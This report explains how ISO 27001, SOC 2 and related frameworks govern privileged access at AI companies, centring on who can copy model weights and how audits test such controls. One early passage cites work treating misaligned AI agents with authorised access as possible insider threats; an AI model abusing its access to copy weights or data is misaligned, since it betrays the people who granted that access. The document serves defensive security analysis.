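# Privileged access requirements in ISO 27001, SOC 2, CIS Controls and PCI DSS

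## What privileged access is and what the four frameworks are

Privileged access means rights on a computer system that go beyond an ordinary user's, such as changing other people's permissions, reading any file or switching off logging. Somebody needs these rights to repair the system when it breaks. ISO 27001, SOC 2, CIS Controls and PCI DSS are four of the best-known security frameworks, which set out how an organisation should grant, limit and check privileged access, among other things. AI companies cite several of them as proof of good security, and outsiders often have little other evidence. For these companies, the hardest question about privileged access is who can copy a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run it.

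### One engineer's account

Suppose an engineer at an AI company manages the storage for its finished models. Her account can read every file there because she sometimes has to find out why one won't load. She needs this access about twice a month, for two hours at a time. If it stays active all year, whether or not she has a task that needs it, she has standing access. The company could instead turn the access on when she states a task and have software remove it automatically after two hours. This is temporary elevation, which vendors also call just-in-time access. In this example, it reduces the time her access is active from 8,760 hours a year to 48. She can still do the same work, but she and anyone who has stolen her password have far less time to copy a model.

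An access review is a periodic check that each account's rights are still authorised and needed. A manager goes down a list and confirms that the engineer still runs the storage, so she keeps her right. The review is good at catching her former colleague, who moved to the sales team in spring and kept his old permissions. But if the company reviews access every quarter and he moved the day after a review, he keeps the right for about three months. A review settles whether a right is still justified, while elevation limits how long it is active, and a company can do either one well and the other badly. For example, it can review every account on schedule, find every right justified, and still have forty people who can copy the weights at any hour.

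Companies can also require multi-party authorisation, which means at least two people must approve or take part in an action. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires several people to approve a grant of access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. If a colleague only has to approve the grant, the engineer can copy the weights alone until it expires. Requiring a colleague to take part in each copy prevents this.

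Counting the people with permission to read the files gives too low a number, though. An administrator who can change permissions can give himself read access, and one who can switch off logging can hide that he used it. Some accounts, called service accounts, are used by software, including AI agents, rather than by people. The servers that answer users' questions have to load the weights whenever they start, so some service account needs to read them without waiting for a human to state a task.

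AI agents make this category bigger and stranger. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes AI models that already have authorised access to classified documents and networks in American national security work, and argues for treating them as a possible insider risk. In OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform*, the manager's tasks include giving agents their own time-bound permissions, with no shared credentials, and replacing "broad standing privilege". The second task suggests that OpenAI still had some of this privilege to replace when it wrote the advertisement.

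Temporary elevation gives the engineer above access for less time and makes that access easier to watch, but if she can get it by asking, she can still copy the files while she has it. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes the definitions in Anthropic's policy for the level of protection it calls ASL-3. The policy counted anyone who had persistent access to systems that process weights, or who could request time-limited access to them, as a "sophisticated insider", and it put the risk from such insiders out of scope. The engineer would count as one whether her access was persistent or temporary.

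### Why weights are unusual

OpenAI has described model weights as "sequences of numbers", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. The description is fair, and weights can be copied like any other files. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes, which is roughly right for a fast connection.

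The size of the files does help defenders. Anthropic has put preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If such a limit held the thief to 100 megabits per second, the same two terabytes would take about 44 hours to copy, long enough for somebody to notice. The limit protects the weights without changing anyone's access rights, which is one reason a list of permissions doesn't fully show who could get a model out.

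A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and the developer can't recall the copy. By contrast, a bank can cancel a stolen card number, and a user can change a stolen password. Leaked medical records can't be recalled either, but stolen weights are also a complete working product, and the developer can no longer watch how anyone uses it, ban an abusive customer or withdraw the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of open-weight models, whose developers release the weights on purpose, except that stolen weights may come without any of the mitigations. This makes access controls more valuable for preventing misuse than for detecting it, because a review in June that finds an unjustified access right is worth much less if somebody used that right in April.

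The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is arguably weak support for any company that cites it in its own favour, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a victim has reasons to keep quiet.

 

In the best-documented insider case at an AI company, evidence at trial showed that a Google engineer named Ding took more than two thousand pages of the company's AI trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He worked at Google throughout, so checking that his account belonged to a current employee would not have stopped him. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign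 intelligence service. After an alleged attempt at secret recording, researchers called for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (October 2026).

### Certification, attestation and self-assessment

An organisation can support a claim about its security through certification, attestation or self-assessment, and companies often confuse these on their websites. Certification is an independent body's written assurance that a management system meets a standard. Attestation is an independent accountant's opinion on a company's statements about its controls, which are the rules, processes and technical measures meant to reduce security risks. In a self-assessment, the organisation answers the questions itself, without needing outside review.

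ISO 27001 is a standard against which organisations can be certified. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly, and the current edition dates from 2022. It sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and responsibilities through which an organisation runs its security. The requirements are generic and intended for organisations of any type or size (IEC, 2022). ISO doesn't certify organisations itself. Separate certification bodies do, and accreditation bodies check those certification bodies. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) is the accreditation body in the United States. Accreditation isn't compulsory, so customers may want to check who issued a certificate.

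SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Customers of companies that handle other people's data, such as cloud providers, use it to find out whether those companies' controls work. A licensed accountant examines the controls and signs an opinion, so the common phrase "SOC 2 certified" is wrong. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, makes this correction in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* and adds that the examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

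She objects to the phrase because a badge makes two very different examinations look alike. An examination can cover any combination of five subjects (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), so the customer has to read the report to learn which controls the accountant looked at. AI companies also use the vocabulary loosely. Anthropic lists SOC 2 on a help page about its "certifications". OpenAI's *Security & privacy* correctly calls SOC 2 an "examination", but under the heading "Our accreditations", a word that ISO reserves for the bodies that do the certifying.

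PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to companies through contracts. The PCI Security Standards Council writes it for everyone who stores, processes or transmits payment card data, or who could affect that data's security. The current version is 4.0.1, published in June 2024, though the Council began work on a successor in 2026 by inviting comments. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the card brands and acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for merchants) decide who has to comply. The Council trains assessors but does not enforce compliance. PYMNTS's *Beyond The Buzzword* explains that smaller merchants may be able to complete a self-assessment questionnaire, while larger ones may need an on-site assessor. A company that is called "PCI compliant" can therefore have been inspected by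 an outsider or have assessed itself.

The CIS Controls are voluntary, and nobody penalises an AI company that stops following them. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, publishes them free of charge as a recommended set of actions for any enterprise that wants to know what to do first. A consortium of companies, agencies and individuals began the work in 2008, and there are now 18 Controls. In April 2026, CIS and two security companies added guides for language models and AI agents (CIS, 2026). An organisation can measure itself with a free tool or hire an assessor. CREST's *CIS Controls Accreditation* describes an accreditation for firms that assess or advise others, but an AI company that adopts the Controls gets no equivalent certificate.

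### Four positions on who decides

The frameworks differ on who should decide how long the engineer's right stays active. Under ISO 27001, the organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match. According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 27001*, the resulting system should fit the organisation's needs. A company that takes the theft of weights seriously can therefore go well beyond any generic list, but a company that doesn't may underestimate the risk in its own assessment and choose weaker controls.

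In SOC 2, an accountant tests what the company promises. This gives outsiders evidence that particular controls worked, but a company can make the test easier to pass by promising less. The CIS Controls and PCI DSS set fixed rules, which are easier to compare between companies and harder to argue away. Their weakness is that the CIS Controls focus on common attacks and PCI DSS focuses on payment cards.

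The remaining option is to write rules specifically for model weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) outline a version that the US government would enforce through inspections and penalties, with protection against nation-state attackers as one of its goals. They expect it to provide the most security of the options they compare and to place the heaviest burden on industry. Whether that burden is justified depends a good deal on how strictly the existing frameworks already require companies to control the engineer's account.

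## How ISO 27001 lets each organisation choose its controls by risk

ISO 27001 leaves most decisions about the engineer's account to her employer. Outside auditors check that the company follows a set process for dealing with its risks, but the company decides how much of the remaining risk to accept.

### Why leave the choice to the organisation?

ISO 27001 has to work for a hospital, a small software firm and an AI company. Suppose it required every administrator right to expire after two hours and a second person to approve each renewal. The engineer could work under that rule quite easily, since she needs her access about twice a month. A small hospital with one administrator on the night shift might be unable to repair its patient records at 3 a.m. until a colleague woke up and approved the renewal. The hospital worries most about losing access to its data, while the AI company worries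 most about somebody copying it, so a rule that makes one safer can make the other less safe.

Organisations should also weigh the cost of a control against the harm to the business of going without it, according to ISO/IEC 27002, a companion standard that gives guidance on controls. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022) reproduces that standard without changes. Finer-grained access rules usually cost more, so under the guidance, business requirements and risk should determine how detailed the rules are.

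Fixed rules also go out of date, and international committees replace them slowly. ISO and IEC published the current ISO 27001 on 25 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their only amendment since then, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), concerns climate action. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 is also still current in December 2026. A project to revise it was proposed only in June 2026, according to *ISO/IEC PWI 27002* (2026), a record kept by Serbia's standards body, ISS.

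ISO27001security's *Generic infosec controls* gives a committee member's unofficial account of that project. About 4% of the committee's roughly 800 experts answered the first call for comments, and AI security was among their most popular suggestions for new controls. The committee expects to discuss a second round of comments in March 2027 and then spend several more years drafting. Some of the experts doubt that the committee can keep up with the technology. A company that uses ISO 27001 can add the theft of model weights to its own risk assessment now, without waiting for the committee.

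ISO 27001 also makes someone accountable for the choice of controls. Each risk has an owner, who approves the plan for treating it and accepts whatever risk remains. If something goes wrong, it is harder for a risk owner to defend having approved permanent access to model weights for forty people than for a manager to defend having followed a fixed rule.

This last argument is strongest when the company that accepts a risk would also suffer the loss. If somebody steals model weights and uses them for cyberattacks, much of the damage falls on people who had no part in the risk assessment. The guidance describes that assessment as one of "risks to the organization". A company can still consider outsiders, and clause 4.2 of ISO 27001 requires it to identify the relevant interested parties and their requirements. But the company decides which of those requirements its security system will address.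 A risk owner can therefore follow the standard and still accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

### From scope to certificate

An organisation that claims to meet ISO 27001 must meet every requirement in Clauses 4 to 10, which describe the management system (ISO/IEC, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2022). It can leave out any of the 93 controls listed in Annex A if it justifies the exclusion.

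The organisation first sets the scope of its management system under clause 4.3. It considers its own circumstances, what interested parties require and how its work depends on other organisations, then documents the boundaries. Everything that follows applies only within them. A company could certify the service its customers use and leave out some of its research systems, so the engineer's storage may not be covered.

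Clause 6.1.2 then requires a risk assessment. The organisation first sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates each risk's consequences and "realistic likelihood", works out the level of risk and compares that level with its criteria. Repeated assessments must produce consistent, valid and comparable results. The standard doesn't prescribe a scale, but many organisations score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

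Suppose the engineer's employer multiplies consequence by likelihood and accepts any risk that scores 8 or less. It gives "an administrator copies the weights" a consequence of 5 and a likelihood of 2. The score is 10, so the company needs to act. It improves its logging, caps how fast data can leave the building, and lowers its likelihood rating to 1. The score falls to 5, which is acceptable, and the engineer still has her standing access. If the company had set its limit at 10, it could have accepted the risk without adding the logging or the cap. Nobody has good data on how often insiders steal model weights, so the choice between a likelihood of 1 and 2 is mostly a matter of judgement, and here it determines whether the company can accept the risk.

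Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation decides how to treat each risk and determines which controls it needs, which it can design itself or take from any source. Only then does it compare its list with Annex A, to verify that it hasn't left out anything necessary. This order makes the annex more of a memory aid, although customers may assume that a certified company does everything in it. ISO and IEC made this clearer in 2022. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* shows that the previous edition described the annex as "a comprehensive list" and the current one describes it as a list of "possible" controls.

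The organisation records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. This document lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether the organisation has implemented them, and the reasons for excluding any Annex A controls. It is probably the most useful document in the process for an outsider who wants to know about administrator access, but it can contain very little detail. "Needed to limit insider risk; implemented" could be a complete entry for privileged access. The organisation doesn't have to publish the statement, but it must make its general security policy available to interested parties "as appropriate".

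To finish this stage, the organisation writes a treatment plan. The risk owners approve it and accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

Clause 9.2 then requires the organisation to run internal audits at planned intervals and to select auditors for objectivity and impartiality. The auditors check whether the system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether people follow it. Top management reviews the results. When the organisation finds a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), clause 10.2 requires it to deal with the failure and check for similar ones elsewhere.

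An organisation that wants a certificate also needs an outside audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides this audit into two stages. In the first, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready for the second, in which they interview staff and examine records to see whether the system works in practice. The organisation must correct any major nonconformity, meaning one that casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its purpose, before it gets a certificate. A minor nonconformity requires only an acceptable plan to correct it.

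The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for a smaller surveillance audit in the first and second years, and for a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Access rights can change much faster than this. If a company gave twenty more people standing access to its weights the week after an audit, the auditors might not return for a year, and even then their sample of records might miss the change.

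### The controls that bear on administrators

Six of the controls in Annex A matter most for the engineer's account. Their numbers overlap with those of the main clauses. For example, control 8.2 covers privileged access, while clause 8.2 covers repeating the risk assessment.

| Control in Annex A | What a company that adopts it has to do | What ISO/IEC 27002 suggests for administrators |
|---|---|---|
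| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Restrict and manage who gets these rights and how they use them | Grant rights for a limited time, set rules for expiry and log all privileged access |
| 5.15 Access control | Set access rules that fit its business and security requirements | Forbid whatever the rules don't expressly permit |
| 5.18 Access rights | Grant, review, change and remove rights according to its own policy | Include privileged rights in regular reviews |
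| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Separate conflicting duties | Have different people request, approve and implement an access right |
| 8.15 Logging | Produce, store, protect and analyse logs | Record the use of privileges and stop administrators deleting logs of their own activity |
| 8.18 Use of privileged utility programs | Tightly control programs that can override other controls | Log every use and limit when the programs are available |

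ISO 27001's whole requirement on privileged access, control 8.2, is one sentence: "The allocation and use of privileged access rights shall be restricted and managed." It sets no maximum number of administrators, no time limit and no rule about who approves a grant. One company could restrict access to forty named people, keep the list up to date and leave their rights on all year, while another could turn the same rights on for two hours at a time. Both could reasonably claim to meet the control, and their certificates would look the same.

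Control 5.18 doesn't fix how often a company reviews access either. The company follows its own policy, so a yearly review is enough if that is what the policy requires. The 2013 edition was slightly stricter on paper, because a separate control required the owners of systems and data to review users' access rights at regular intervals. ANSI's comparison shows that ISO and IEC merged that control into 5.18. For access rights, the word "regular" now appears only in the guidance.

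Similarly, the 2013 edition had a separate control requiring companies to record what administrators did and review the logs regularly. That control is now part of 8.15, which covers logs of "activities" in general. A company would still find it hard to justify recording everyone except its administrators, but readers now have to infer a duty that used to be explicit.

Segregation of duties stops the engineer from approving her own request. The guidance also recommends considering whether people could collude, and suggests monitoring, audit trails and supervision for organisations too small to separate every role. Segregation of duties is still weaker than requiring two people to take part each time the weights are copied.

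Control 8.18 is easy to forget when counting who can reach a model's weights. It covers tools such as debuggers, network tools and backup programs, some of which can bypass ordinary file permissions. Someone who can run a backup program, for example, may be able to copy a model without being on the list of people allowed to read it.

These controls apply to software as well as people. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, control 8.2 is meant to cover software components and services, and the guidance on identities recommends independent oversight of any non-human entity's account, which would include an AI agent's. However, most of the detailed advice on privileged access is written for users who have duties, competence and responsibilities, so it is less helpful for the service accounts that load model weights onto servers.

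### Why the advice on temporary elevation doesn't bind

The guidance on control 8.2 covers the engineer's situation almost exactly. One of its twelve points is to grant privileged access "just for the time window necessary to implement approved changes or activities". The guidance calls this a "break glass procedure", although security staff usually keep that phrase for emergencies, and adds that companies often automate it with software. Other points include setting rules for when privileged rights expire, giving each administrator a separate identity, and reviewing privileged users regularly and after any organisational change. If the engineer's employer followed all this advice, she would have temporary elevation, and the company would have a record of each time she used it.

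A company certified to ISO 27001 doesn't have to follow the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002. Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Control 8.2 has the same wording in both standards, except that ISO 27001 uses "shall" and ISO/IEC 27002 uses "should". The advice about time windows is weaker still, because it comes in a list of things that "should be considered". If the company considered temporary elevation for the engineer, decided that it would slow down repairs and left her access on, it would arguably have done what the guidance recommends.

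A standard can also make another document binding by citing it as a source of requirements. ISO 27001 lists only one such document, the overview standard ISO/IEC 27000, which supplies its definitions. It lists ISO/IEC 27002 in the bibliography instead. DQS, a certification body, says the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 doesn't directly affect the validity of existing certificates.

The company can still make the advice binding on itself. If its access policy limits administrators' rights to two hours, auditors can treat a right that lasts a week as a nonconformity, because control 5.18 requires the company to follow its policy. A customer could also require temporary elevation in a contract, and the company could then treat it as one of the requirements its management system has to meet. This gives companies an incentive to write vague policies, because a company with a strict, detailed policy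 has more ways to fail an audit, even if its weights are much safer.

### Accepting standing access as a residual risk

Suppose a company has forty people who can copy its model weights at any hour. Its risk assessment includes the possibility that one of them steals a model. The company considers granting access only temporarily, but its engineers object that they would need longer to fix a broken service. It decides to keep permanent access, require a director's approval for each new person, log every time somebody reads the files, and review the access list once a year. Its Statement of Applicability lists control 8.2 as necessary and implemented. The head of infrastructure owns the risk, approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

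This company can adopt control 8.2, leave the access on and still get a certificate. Excluding the control would be hard to justify for any company that has administrators.

Auditors can't report a nonconformity just because they would have chosen temporary elevation. They have to show that the company failed to meet a requirement. For example, they can object if the company's own limit is 8 and it accepted a risk that scored 10 without explaining why. They can also object if the risk owner never accepted the residual risk, or if the annual review didn't take place.

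They can question the score, because the likelihood has to be realistic. A company would have trouble defending the lowest possible score a few months after catching an administrator with files he shouldn't have had. They can also question whether the assessment is out of date. Clause 8.2 requires a new one when significant changes occur, and a company that has just trained a far more capable model should probably reconsider what a thief could do with it.

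The auditors might also find that the controls don't work as the company described. For example, thirty of the forty people may have moved to other teams and no longer need the access, which makes it hard to claim that the company restricts and manages it. Or all forty may be able to delete the logs of what they read, which conflicts with the requirement in control 8.15 to protect logs.

The auditors have much weaker grounds for objecting if the company set a high limit for acceptable risk from the start and applied it consistently. Clause 6.1.2 requires a limit but doesn't restrict how high it can be. Auditors who think the company is too relaxed about stolen weights can record temporary elevation as an area for improvement, but the company can decline to adopt it and keep its certificate.

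## How SOC 2 tests the controls a company sets for itself

The AICPA publishes the criteria for a SOC 2 examination, but each company writes its own controls to meet them. What a SOC 2 report can show about the engineer's account therefore depends mostly on how her employer worded the control that covers it.

### Why test a company against its own promises?

A full SOC 2 report shows customers which rules a company applies to its administrators, while an ISO 27001 certificate does not. The report states each control, how the accountant tested it and what the test found. If a control says "production access expires after eight hours", customers know what the company has committed to and can see whether the accountant found anyone whose access lasted longer.

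The accountant can also look at how the controls worked over several months. A company that cleans up its access lists the week before an inspection would still have to forge any approvals that nobody gave months earlier.

Even when their overall opinion is favourable, accountants list the exceptions they find, meaning cases where a control didn't work as described. This lets customers reach their own conclusions. Suppose an accountant checks 25 people who left the company and finds that two kept their administrator rights for a month. The accountant may conclude that another control made up for this, such as collecting leavers' laptops on their last day, but a customer worried about stolen model weights may disagree.

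Like ISO 27001, SOC 2 lets an AI company add new protections for its weights without waiting for a committee. The company can also ask for a "SOC 2 plus" examination, which also maps its controls to another framework. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) gives American health privacy rules as a common example, and a company could presumably use a framework for securing model weights in the same way.

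This testing relies on careful accountants. Demand for SOC 2 has grown enough that the AICPA has issued guidance for the peer reviewers who check the accountants' work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. But even a careful accountant tests only the controls on the company's list.

### From the criteria to the opinion

The examination starts from the Trust Services Criteria, the AICPA's list of results that a company's controls should achieve. Colby counts 61 criteria across the five subjects an examination can cover. Security is the only subject every SOC 2 examination must include, and it accounts for 33 of the criteria. A criterion might require a company to give people access according to their roles, but the company decides how.

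The accountant judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep its own service commitments and meet the related system requirements. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines these commitments as declarations that management makes to customers about how its systems perform, generally in contracts, service agreements or public statements.

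This definition causes a problem for model weights. An AI company's customers mostly want their own prompts and files to stay private, and the company could keep that promise even if an employee stole its best model. If the company's commitments and system requirements don't cover the weights, the theft might not count as a failure. The criteria allow the company to include weights in them. The AICPA lists the theft of information under security, and it allows confidential information to include trade secrets and intellectual property.

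An AI company that publishes a policy for protecting its weights may already have done this, since public statements can be commitments. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) encourages companies to check whether the security frameworks they have adopted could be service commitments. But a service commitment is a promise to customers about the service they buy, and a company writes a safety policy for the general public. An accountant could reasonably accept either reading.

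Management then describes the system, including its services, infrastructure, software, staff, data and boundaries, and the accountant checks that the description is fair. According to EY, the AICPA's 2022 guidance is that the description should give enough detail about the main commitments, and that pointing readers to a description published elsewhere is often insufficient. A fair description can cover one system and leave out the rest of the company. AI companies' reports, for example, cover particular products.

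Management then lists its controls, matches each one to the criteria it supports, and signs an assertion that the controls were suitable and, in a longer examination, that they worked. The accountant tests the controls by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records or repeating the control, usually on a sample of cases. The result beside each control is often just "no exceptions noted".

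Finally, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively. An unqualified, or clean, opinion means the accountant found no material problem with any of these. A qualified opinion means the accountant agrees with management except for a stated problem, such as the company being slow to remove former employees' access. If the problems are both serious and widespread, the accountant gives an adverse opinion. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

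An exception doesn't automatically lead to a qualified opinion. The accountant considers how serious it was and whether another control achieved the same result. Customers who read only the opinion can therefore miss exceptions described later in the report.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 2 report covers how the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months. A Type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls on a single date. It gives no opinion on whether they worked over time and no detailed list of tests. If the engineer's employer switched on a new access tool on 29 June, it could get a clean Type 1 report as of 30 June, which would contain no evidence that anyone used the tool in July. Starting with Type 1 is reasonable when a company's controls are new, but a customer who sees only "SOC 2" on a website can't tell which type the company has.

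Even a Type 2 report is slightly out of date when it arrives, because the accountant has to finish the work after the period ends. To cover the gap, management often writes a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the accountant doesn't examine the letter.

According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, use of the full SOC 2 report is restricted to the company and to others who know enough about the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Companies can publish a shorter report, called SOC 3, which contains an opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed tests and results, so members of the public can't learn from it how the accountant tested an AI company's controls.

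### What CC6.1, CC6.2 and CC6.3 require

Three of the security criteria matter most for administrators. Under each, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are features that good controls often have. It revised many of these points in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged.

| Criterion | What the company has to do | Points of focus that matter for administrators |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Protect its information assets with access security software, infrastructure and architecture | Restrict access, authenticate users and assess new architectures before using them |
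| CC6.2 | Register and authorise users before giving them credentials, and remove the credentials when that authorisation ends | Check periodically that credentials are still valid |
| CC6.3 | Authorise, change and remove access according to roles, responsibilities or the system's design | Remove access that people no longer need, use structures such as role-based access, and review roles and rules periodically |

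In role-based access, the company attaches rights to a role, such as "storage administrator", and assigns people to it. When the engineer's colleague moves to sales, the company can take away one role instead of tracking down thirty separate permissions. This makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people have the role or how long they keep it.

The point of focus on removal doesn't define what it means to need access. The engineer uses her access for about four hours a month. Her employer could say that she needs it only during those hours, or for as long as repairing the storage is her job. Most companies would probably choose the second, because it's how they already think about jobs and permissions.

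Cloudaware's *CC6.3 The entity authorizes, modifies, or removes access to data, software, functions* reproduces the SOC 2 criterion, which requires companies to manage access while "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". Least privilege means that people should have only the rights their work requires. As with the ISO guidance, a company could consider shorter access, reject it and still comply, though an accountant might object that permanent access conflicts with least privilege.

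The criteria and points of focus don't set an interval for access reviews either, and the AICPA only calls them "periodic". Many companies promise quarterly reviews, but a company that promised yearly ones could meet the criteria if its accountant agreed that this was often enough for the risk. For access to something as valuable as model weights, an accountant might well want more than one review a year.

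EY notes that the points of focus, as revised in 2022, encourage companies to consider every type of access, including system and service accounts. This helps because a company that reviewed only its employees' access would miss the accounts that load model weights onto servers and any AI agents with their own accounts.

The AICPA doesn't require companies to meet every point of focus, or even to assess whether they have addressed each one. Colby counts almost 300 of them. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the test is whether the controls materially meet the criteria. A company with forty administrators and no access reviews would still have to explain how its controls meet them. It might argue that its software removes all administrator rights after four hours, which leaves little to review, but someone should still check who is allowed to request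 access.

CC6.1 to CC6.3 do not require elevated access to be temporary. KirkpatrickPrice's *Common Criteria 6.3*, a guide from an audit firm, suggests that companies ask whether they have a process for granting access, a process for removing it when people no longer need it, and role-based controls. A company could truthfully answer yes to all three questions even if all forty of its engineers could copy its model weights at any time.

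### Two control statements for the same administrators

Suppose two AI companies each have forty administrators who sometimes need access to the storage that holds model weights. Both companies include that storage in the system their SOC 2 auditors examine. One company's control is "access is approved by a manager and reviewed quarterly". The other's is "no account holds access to weight storage outside an approved four-hour window".

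To test the quarterly-review control, the accountant gets a list of everyone who received access during the period, picks some of them and asks for their managers' approvals. A six-month period should also include two reviews. The accountant checks that managers did both on time, using a complete list of accounts, and that the company removed any access they rejected. If these checks pass, the control worked and the opinion can be clean, even though all forty people could have copied the weights at any hour of those six months. Their access is consistent with the control because their managers approved it and confirmed it twice.

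The four-hour control takes more work to test. The accountant inspects the settings of the software that grants access, compares some of the grants with their approvals, and checks that each one ended within four hours. The accountant should also look at the storage system's own permissions, in case an account has access that the software didn't grant. If the accountant finds no problems, this opinion can be clean too.

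Only the four-hour control rules out standing access. If each administrator uses two windows a month, the forty administrators have 3,840 hours of active access a year, compared with 350,400 under the quarterly-review control. On average, fewer than one of them can copy the weights at any moment. The two opinions could have identical wording, so a customer has to read the control list to see the difference.

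The company with the stricter control is also more likely to have an exception in its report. If its software crashed and left an engineer with access for nine hours, an accountant who found this would have to list it as an exception. At the company with quarterly reviews, the same engineer could have had access for the full six months without causing an exception. Customers who only count exceptions would choose the company with the weaker control.

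The four-hour control doesn't stop an engineer from requesting one window after another, as long as somebody keeps approving them. Its "no account" wording also covers service accounts, so if the servers that run the model read from the weight storage whenever they restart, the company breaks its own rule almost immediately. The company could copy the weights to the servers during approved windows and let them restart from those copies. But the copies might fall outside what the company calls "weight storage", and the people who manage the servers might have standing access to the copies. The company could instead change the wording to "no employee account", which is easier to meet but doesn't cover AI agents.

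An accountant who prefers four-hour access windows can't normally insist on them, but a customer may be able to. If the company promises in a contract that nobody will have standing access to the weights, quarterly reviews no longer give reasonable assurance that it will keep its commitments. The accountant should then find the design of the control unsuitable, even if managers did every review on time.

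### Cloud hosts and customers

AI companies often keep their model weights on a supplier's computers. In a SOC 2 examination, management can choose how to treat such a supplier. Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the accountant tests them. Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier's services and lists the controls the company assumes the supplier has, but the accountant does not test the supplier's controls.

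Carving out a large cloud host is often the practical choice, because the host has thousands of customers and can't easily take part in an examination for each of them. The engineer's employer might have excellent rules for its own forty administrators, but with a carve-out the opinion doesn't cover the cloud host's staff who maintain the disks. Encryption can make it harder for those staff to read the weights, depending on who controls the keys.

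A customer who wants assurance about the cloud host's controls can ask for the host's own SOC 2 report. The customer then has to check that the report covers the right service and roughly the same months, and that the host's controls match the ones the AI company assumed it had. The carve-out applies only to the host's work. If the AI company gives an employee full administrator rights over its cloud account, the company is still responsible for managing those rights.

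SOC 2 reports also list controls that the company leaves to its customers. For example, an AI company may assume that customers protect their own passwords and close the accounts of people who leave. If a customer fails to do this, the auditor can still give the AI company a clean opinion. These controls normally matter more for customers' data than for model weights, because a thief with a stolen customer password can normally use the model but not copy it. They matter more for weights if the developer lets a customer run the model on the customer's own servers, because the customer's administrators may be able to copy the files.

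The AICPA has another examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, that would avoid the carve-out. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, it generally covers an entire organisation, and management is responsible for every control in the cybersecurity programme even when a third party performs it. The controls are assessed against the organisation's own cybersecurity objectives, so an AI company could make protecting its weights one of them. The report is suitable for the general public, but it doesn't include the tests and results that make a Type 2 report so useful, so readers would see less evidence for each control.

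### What the AICPA is changing

As of December 2026, the 2017 criteria and the 2022 points of focus still apply, but the AICPA has proposed replacing them, so CC6.1 to CC6.3 could change. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would combine overlapping concepts, remove criteria that are no longer necessary and add requirements in areas that need more attention.

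The draft also adds points of focus on AI. Umesh lists their subjects as AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and automated decision-making. The list does not include theft of model weights or temporary privilege elevation. AI governance could cover both, but only if a company interprets it that broadly.

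In November 2026, the AICPA also asked for comments on new criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These could matter as much as the access criteria, because outsiders can't judge a control on "weight storage" unless the description makes clear which copies of the weights the control covers.

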